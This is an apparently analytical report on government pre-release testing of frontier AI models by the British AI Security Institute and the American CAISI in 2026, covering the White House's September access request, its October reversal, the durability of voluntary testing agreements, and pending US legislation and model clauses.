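On 22 September Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York. He used the trip to promote UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that day, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give UK AISI new models until American officials had tested them.

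The request came from Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared models with partners abroad, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. No text of the request seems to have been published. Kelly wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but the reporting behind the article established only that officials had asked.

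June's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners had also come from ONCD and the White House science office. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI's system card shows that UK AISI nevertheless tested GPT-5.6.

By August, Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who received their most sensitive models, two people told CNBC, though the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays the report. If the report is accurate, Anthropic could not have added UK AISI to the Mythos 5.1 list on its own.

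The September request also resembled Trump's June order, which lets American officials see the most capable models before any "trusted partner". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, interpreted the order and the restriction on Anthropic together as a shift towards treating access to frontier models as a security question. The order did not mention UK AISI, but ONCD's request gave American officials the same priority over the British testers, who until then had dealt with the companies directly.

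UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, so the American policy of reviewing new models first did not always exclude the British, perhaps because American officials had finished with Astra early enough. Formally, ONCD was asking only to go first. Going second would still leave UK AISI less time before a launch, and it might never get to test a model released only to American customers.

There is a reasonable case for the request. A model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with access creates more opportunities to steal credentials or leak results. But UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April without any reported leak, and had worked with CAISI on a Chinese model as recently as July. Its tests also benefit Americans, because a company that fixes a flaw found in London fixes it for all its customers. Miles Brundage, a former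 OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI.

According to Business Standard, British officials played down the effect of the request and stressed how closely the two countries were working together. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation, one of Burnham's wider ambitions, as a "globalist scheme".

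### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request after lobbying by Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, said this allowed American developers to give Britain early access without "running afoul" of Trump's administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

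Narayan confirmed the news in a speech in London the next day. He said Britain had worked closely with the American government to "retain access" for UK AISI to the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's account, he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked. No American official is known to have confirmed the reversal on the record.

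Whether access had resumed is less clear. Narayan said the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is direct evidence of access to a current American model, but the reports of ONCD's request named OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google may never have stopped supplying its models. Narayan did not name the other models, and he spoke of the agreement with Washington in the future tense, saying he was confident the institute "will be able to" test the latest models.

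OpenAI's cooperation is the better documented of the two, because UK AISI needed the company's help for the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that it published in December. But those tests may have taken place after the model's release.

There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the company joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in supporting a new British biosecurity laboratory on 24 October, and offered credits for using its models. This shows that the two sides were on good terms, but credits buy access to models already on sale. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI is known to have announced that the institute received Mythos 5.1 or tested a later Anthropic model before its launch. The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next launches would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. The simplest proof would be an Anthropic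 system card crediting UK AISI with tests on a model released after 12 October.

The reversal may also be temporary. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). ONCD had made its request without a published rule, so it could repeat it just as easily. It is unclear whether American officials gave up their claim to examine models first or only agreed that the British could begin before the Americans had finished.

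### Why Washington could interrupt British access

Neither of the British transitions gave companies a reason to stop giving access to their models. Labour wanted more testing than the Conservatives, and Burnham made UK AISI central to his foreign policy. Access therefore continued through both, but nobody knows what would happen to it under a prime minister who disliked the institute.

The American change of president in January 2025 did not interrupt British access either, and UK AISI kept testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that year. Problems began in 2026, after models had become much better at hacking and White House security officials had gained a larger role in deciding who could use them. The president was still the same, and the important change was in how these officials viewed unreleased models.

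American officials could also penalize Anthropic for refusing, as the June restriction had shown, and the Commerce Department could bring that restriction back. Most of UK AISI's staff are presumably foreign nationals, the group to whom Anthropic had just been forbidden to give two models. A cautious lawyer might have advised against sending them a third even if no official had asked the company to withhold it. Britain could offer Anthropic expert testing and public contracts, but could not compensate it for another shutdown.

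This may explain why OpenAI gave UK AISI its model that week and Anthropic did not. OpenAI had not been under an export restriction. It also planned to offer Astra widely, while Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 relaxed safeguards and reserved it for a few American organisations. The evidence does not show which difference mattered more, or whether ONCD's request reached Anthropic before 1 September.

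Some critics think the British government could fix the problem. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law requiring testing would help UK AISI deal with a company that simply found testing inconvenient, but it would probably have helped less with Mythos 5.1. Parliament can set conditions for products sold in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering the model there. If American export rules had forbidden what a British statute required, the company would have had to break one of them or stay out of the British market.

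Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, doubts that the arrangement will last. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may regard a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is some evidence against his view, since a minister's lobbying apparently changed American policy within three weeks. Narayan nevertheless drew a similar lesson about dependence. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, his speech was to argue that Britain needed to develop more of its own technology to gain a greater say over AI.

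## Why some arrangements lasted and others lapsed

In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after British tests, while Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without them. Both companies are American, both had worked with UK AISI for about two years, and no published term required either to supply a particular model. Any explanation of why testing arrangements last has to account for this difference and for the many tests that went ahead through changes of government.

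### The cases side by side

No government or company has announced the end of an agreement, but the agreements have differed in practice. American officials halted CAISI's public reports in June 2026, and UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1 that September. The table compares the conditions behind each relationship.

| Case | Legal force | Political sponsor | Testers' funding | Staff continuity | Company's motive | Exposure to another government |
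|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the US | Unpublished memorandum, probably not binding | Biden's White House, then Lutnick and the AI Action Plan | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Three directors gone between February 2025 and July 2026 | One federal tester instead of many state rules; classified knowledge | Low |
| Anthropic and the US | Same | Same, with the Pentagon hostile from March 2026 | Same | Same | Expert testing; in June 2026, getting its models back on sale | Low |
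| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and the US | Unpublished agreements, probably not binding | Lutnick and the Action Plan | Same | Director left 11 weeks after they signed | Mostly unstated; perhaps to avoid a mandatory review | Low |
| OpenAI and the UK | Published memorandum, expressly not binding; testing terms private | Sunak, Starmer, Burnham | About eight times the American figure | New directors, but tests continued | Expert testing; government business | High |
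| Anthropic and the UK | Published memorandum; testing terms private | Same | Same | Same | Expert testing; government business | Very high, after the American export controls of June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the UK | Memoranda on research and on testing | Same | Same | Same | Joint research; similar terms in both countries | High, though reports of the White House request did not name them |

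The Associated Press put the American unit's budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million a year for UK AISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the American unit for fiscal 2026, so NIST could legally spend less.

The six rows are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the American companies all dealt with the same office and went through the same changes of director. Several possible causes also coincided between January and July 2025, when the American testers got a new president, lost their director, faced staff cuts, changed their name and gained a place in the Action Plan. Looking at one office is not enough to separate the effects of these events. A counterexample can still show that a condition was not enough on its own to keep testing going,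 or that testing could continue without it.

### What kept testing going

The Trump administration could easily keep the 2024 memoranda, which required no vote in Congress and no payment to the companies. It would also have gained little by ending agreements that the companies had entered willingly. Biden's reporting requirement, by contrast, imposed a duty on developers, so Trump could please them by revoking it on his first day. Undemanding terms helped the memoranda survive, but such terms did not guarantee testing. UK AISI's arrangement with Anthropic was also voluntary, and it did not produce a test of Mythos 5.1. Officials also had the May 2026 announcement taken down from NIST's website, although leaving it up would have required nothing of them.

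Describing testing as national security work explains its later expansion, including the three agreements of May 2026, better than it explains the survival of the first two agreements. Many people credit the new description for the survival of testing. Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025 gave the testers a purpose that the administration could defend, and CAISI kept testing models although Axios had reported that it would probably turn from AI safety to speeding up AI. But American testers had examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 between the inauguration and Lutnick's statement, so testing had already lasted more than four months without the new description. In Britain, testing had survived Labour's election victory, which came seven months before the government renamed the institute.

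**The companies had their own reasons to stay in the agreements.** OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) lists federal resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, secure computers, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. OpenAI also wanted one set of rules, and asked Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal law was in place. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that officials were testing models that summer before they had finished the federal framework, and that the companies had learned they needed "a consistent and repeatable approach".

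Classified knowledge does not seem to have been the main attraction for OpenAI, since it did not fully welcome an NSA-led process. It called Trump's order of the same day "an important step forward", but it wanted CAISI at the centre, with the security agencies lending CAISI people and data. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) highlighted this preference for a civilian agency. OpenAI seems to have wanted the agencies' knowledge without their control over its releases. It is also hard to explain by these motives why Meta has not announced an agreement with CAISI, since it could use the same expertise and the same single contact.

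Good working relationships between engineers can keep a testing programme going when leaders are in conflict. CAISI signed agreements with three companies about two weeks after the White House had reportedly asked its new director, Collin Burns, to resign. In June 2026, its researchers tested Anthropic's repaired safeguards while their department was restricting the company's models. Engineers who trust each other can arrange a test quickly, but they cannot overrule a company lawyer who fears another shutdown. UK AISI had a similar history with Anthropic and still did not get Mythos 5.1.

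These relationships also depend on people whom AI companies want to hire. Anthropic, for example, hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. NIST presumably faces a similar pay gap when hiring testers.

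A larger budget lets testers learn more from a model and makes them more useful to the company that owns it, but the company still decides whether to hand it over. If one employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. UK AISI, with eight times that budget, can build simulated networks for models to attack and has 12 confirmed tests in the release table above, against the American body's 8. Even so, Anthropic left UK AISI out in September.

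The best explanation of the Mythos 5.1 lapse is Anthropic's exposure to the US government, since the company had just been through an American export ban. But OpenAI also depended on American goodwill and still gave UK AISI its model, so exposure alone was not enough to stop a test.

### Features that help and harm

Flexible terms let OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiate their memoranda to suit the Trump administration without involving Congress or a court. If the memoranda had fixed a list of tests and promised joint work with the British, officials might have had to choose between accepting Biden's terms and ending the agreements. But the same flexibility also let officials suspend part of the work by telling staff to stop. A company can also avoid part of the work by deciding that a model for selected customers is not a major release. Neither side has to explain such a decision, because it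 doesn't clearly break a promise.

In 2025 the security argument also gave the administration a reason to keep a body that Biden had created. By 2026 models could find and exploit software flaws, and the same argument led officials who believed it to ask who should see the test results and which customers should get the models. Hashim reports that when the White House limited access to GPT-5.6 in June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for a time. Hashim called this the clearest sign yet of a licensing regime. He welcomed the government's willingness to act, although it had no defined standard for a safe model.

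David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment no matter who ran it, according to the Hindustan Times. A security mission gives testers influential supporters who may take over their work, but it can also alarm officials who want fast releases.

Britain's experience suggests that the security argument does not always lead to secrecy and restrictions. Its government also put security first in February 2025, but UK AISI kept publishing tests. British ministers could not block an American company's model with an export directive, so they had fewer ways to act on a frightening result. Secrecy and restrictions seem most likely where the officials who receive test results can also block the product's sale.

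### A statute for the American testers

Congress could establish CAISI in law so that a Commerce Secretary could not abolish it. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for this in January 2026. He thought it "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" when the institute and CAISI, its successor, had many of the same functions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law.

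Kratsios, however, told the hearing that standards were "the focus that they should have", and he later became one of the two White House officials whom Lutnick invited to manage CAISI. A statute written to his preference could preserve CAISI but leave little room for testing. Supporters of testing would need the law to require CAISI to test models and report the results. Otherwise a permanent office could stop reporting, just as a temporary one did.

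Several bills were before Congress in late 2026, and they would do quite different things.

| Bill | Effect on government testing | Progress by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law and widens powers to hire technical experts | Four senators from both parties introduced it on 26 February |
| House bill on the AI testing center | Puts CAISI into law under a new name; authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June; no reported floor vote |
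| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and incident reports from large developers; independent organisations do the checking | Introduced on 23 July; its authors were in dispute over a rewrite |
| American AI Security Act | Makes developers submit covered models to the NSA before release | Introduced on 10 November; now before two House committees |

An earlier version of the Senate bill cleared committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, but support from both parties was not enough to pass it. The House committee's version would rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name in four years if Congress acts soon.

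CAISI's funding is modest beside Britain's. Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because, he conceded, nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring "critical technical experts", Roll Call reports. The discussion draft he published on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had included $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

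Even that figure would only be an authorisation, which permits spending but doesn't provide the money. The money comes from a separate appropriation, usually for a single year, and legislators often appropriate less than they have authorised. A fixed appropriation over several years would make it harder for a hostile White House or Congress to underfund the testers. The objections are that annual budgets are one of Congress's main controls over an agency, and that models change so quickly that a sum set now may soon be wrong. A guaranteed minimum with annual additions would partly answer these objections.

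OpenAI proposed a more ambitious law. CAISI's director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. It would get classified computing and the faster hiring powers that the government used for its semiconductor programme. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and the developer would have to disclose the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

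That last rule protects companies from delays at CAISI, but it also makes the testing duty depend on the agency's budget. Congress could weaken testing without a repeal vote by leaving CAISI too short of staff to meet its deadlines. A higher reporting line would help a director get quick decisions from the cabinet, but it would also give cabinet members more direct influence over the testers.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would also have to give the NSA information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would take 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, although this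 bill too lets them go ahead if the government misses its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill would make access mandatory, but it would put an intelligence agency in charge of the reviews, and developers would have much more to lose from a bad result.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices.

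The result put the pending bills under time pressure. The old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces of his package for a floor vote in December. None had reached the floor by then. If the House runs out of time, someone will have to reintroduce the CAISI bill, and Obernolte will be in the minority. The committee's unanimous vote would help a new sponsor.

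The FRONTIER Act may lose its bipartisan backing. Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is reworking it and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI, which wants a single national rule, would presumably like the narrower override less. The parties still cooperate to some extent, and members of both founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House that month.

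Democrats will be able to investigate sooner than they can legislate. From January, committees under Democratic control can subpoena the withdrawn documents and the explanations that Ro Khanna could only request in August. The administration could resist in court, but staying silent would have more serious consequences than before.

A new testing law will still need Republican support. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. A modest law that keeps and funds CAISI is therefore more likely to pass in 2027 than one that makes review mandatory, though at least one Republican, Lawler, has joined Gottheimer, a Democrat, in supporting mandatory review.

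### Clauses for the next agreement

Companies and officials could improve their agreements without waiting for Congress. No published agreement contains the five illustrative clauses below in this form. Courts could not enforce them in a memorandum, but each would make a lapse easier to recognise.

- **Successors:** "These terms apply to any office that takes over the testing. If the work leaves the Commerce Department, the company may withdraw at once." This would have given companies a say when officials planned to move CAISSI's leaders to the White House in October 2026. A government may object that it would be inviting companies to veto its internal organisation.

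- **Notice:** "Either side may leave after 60 days' notice. A side that suspends testing will tell the other within five working days and publish the fact within 30." Officials might reasonably want an exception for emergencies. An exception without a time limit would make the clause useless, because every suspension could become an emergency.

- **Minimum access:** "Testers will have a near-final version for at least 20 working days, half of them with reduced safeguards, before anyone outside the company receives the model." Counting from the first outside customer would cover limited releases such as Mythos 5.1. Companies that release several models a month would complain of delay, and a small testing body could not use 20 days on each. Shorter periods for minor updates would help both sides, provided that they had agreed beforehand what counts as minor.

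- **Publication:** "Either side may announce that a test took place, with its dates and subjects, on the day of release. Technical findings will follow within 90 days unless they would help an attacker." Separating the fact of a test from its findings would let outsiders measure lead time and coverage. Somebody still has to judge what would help an attacker, and an official who wants silence will judge broadly.

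- **Allied testers:** "Nothing here prevents the company from giving named allied governments the same access at the same time." OpenAI asked for something similar in June, when it wrote that companies should stay free to share models with trusted evaluators and testing partners "before or alongside CAISI review". The clause would have shown that the White House's September request broke with agreed practice. It would not have protected Anthropic from export law, which overrides a memorandum. For that, the Commerce Department would have to grant UK AISI's staff a standing licence in advance, and security officials would object that they cannot approve access to a model whose abilities nobody has yet measured.

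### Would binding terms make companies share less?

Companies now give testers more than any published term requires. For example, OpenAI holds weekly sessions with UK AISI, and Anthropic provides unprotected models. A legal duty would have to define which models it covers, which version the company must hand over, and when. The company's lawyers would then have a reason to treat that minimum as its full obligation, and weekly experiments outside the definition might be the first thing the company cuts.

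The Gottheimer bill would also strengthen developers' incentive to hide weaknesses, because a bad review could delay a release. Test records could become evidence in a lawsuit, so staff who now describe a weakness frankly in a message to a government scientist might write less down.

However, voluntary sharing has already failed in at least one important case, and since April 2026 the public has had little evidence of how much sharing happens in the United States. A requirement that applies to every company also keeps cooperative ones from falling behind, because rivals cannot launch first while one company goes through a long test.

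OpenAI's position suggests that companies object more to a government veto over releases than to mandatory testing. After asking for mandatory evaluations in June, it called for binding national safety rules in September and pressed Congress to act before the recess, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI fordert verpflichtende nationale Sicherheitsregeln für KI*. A follow-up paper, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, repeated the call for public bodies able to test models before release. OpenAI is not neutral, because it already knows how to work with government testers and smaller rivals would have to learn. The rules it supports would also leave the decision to launch with the developer. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, a power that OpenAI's June proposal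 withheld from CAISI.

A law can also encourage sharing by protecting those who share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats with one another and the government. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress in November 2026 to extend it for ten years. They argued that the speed of sharing depends on the law's "legal certainty", according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Congress could give similar protection to AI test results and forbid regulators to use them as evidence of past wrongdoing.

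The same act shows the risk of relying on statutes alone. It had a ten-year limit, and Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026. A longer extension is in the House's annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill after a vote to start debate failed in July.

Legal protection would also have limits. A government can promise not to fine a company for what a test reveals, but it cannot credibly promise to ignore a model that gives users a working method for attacking a power grid. Some developers will therefore hesitate to show their most alarming models early, whatever the agreement's terms.
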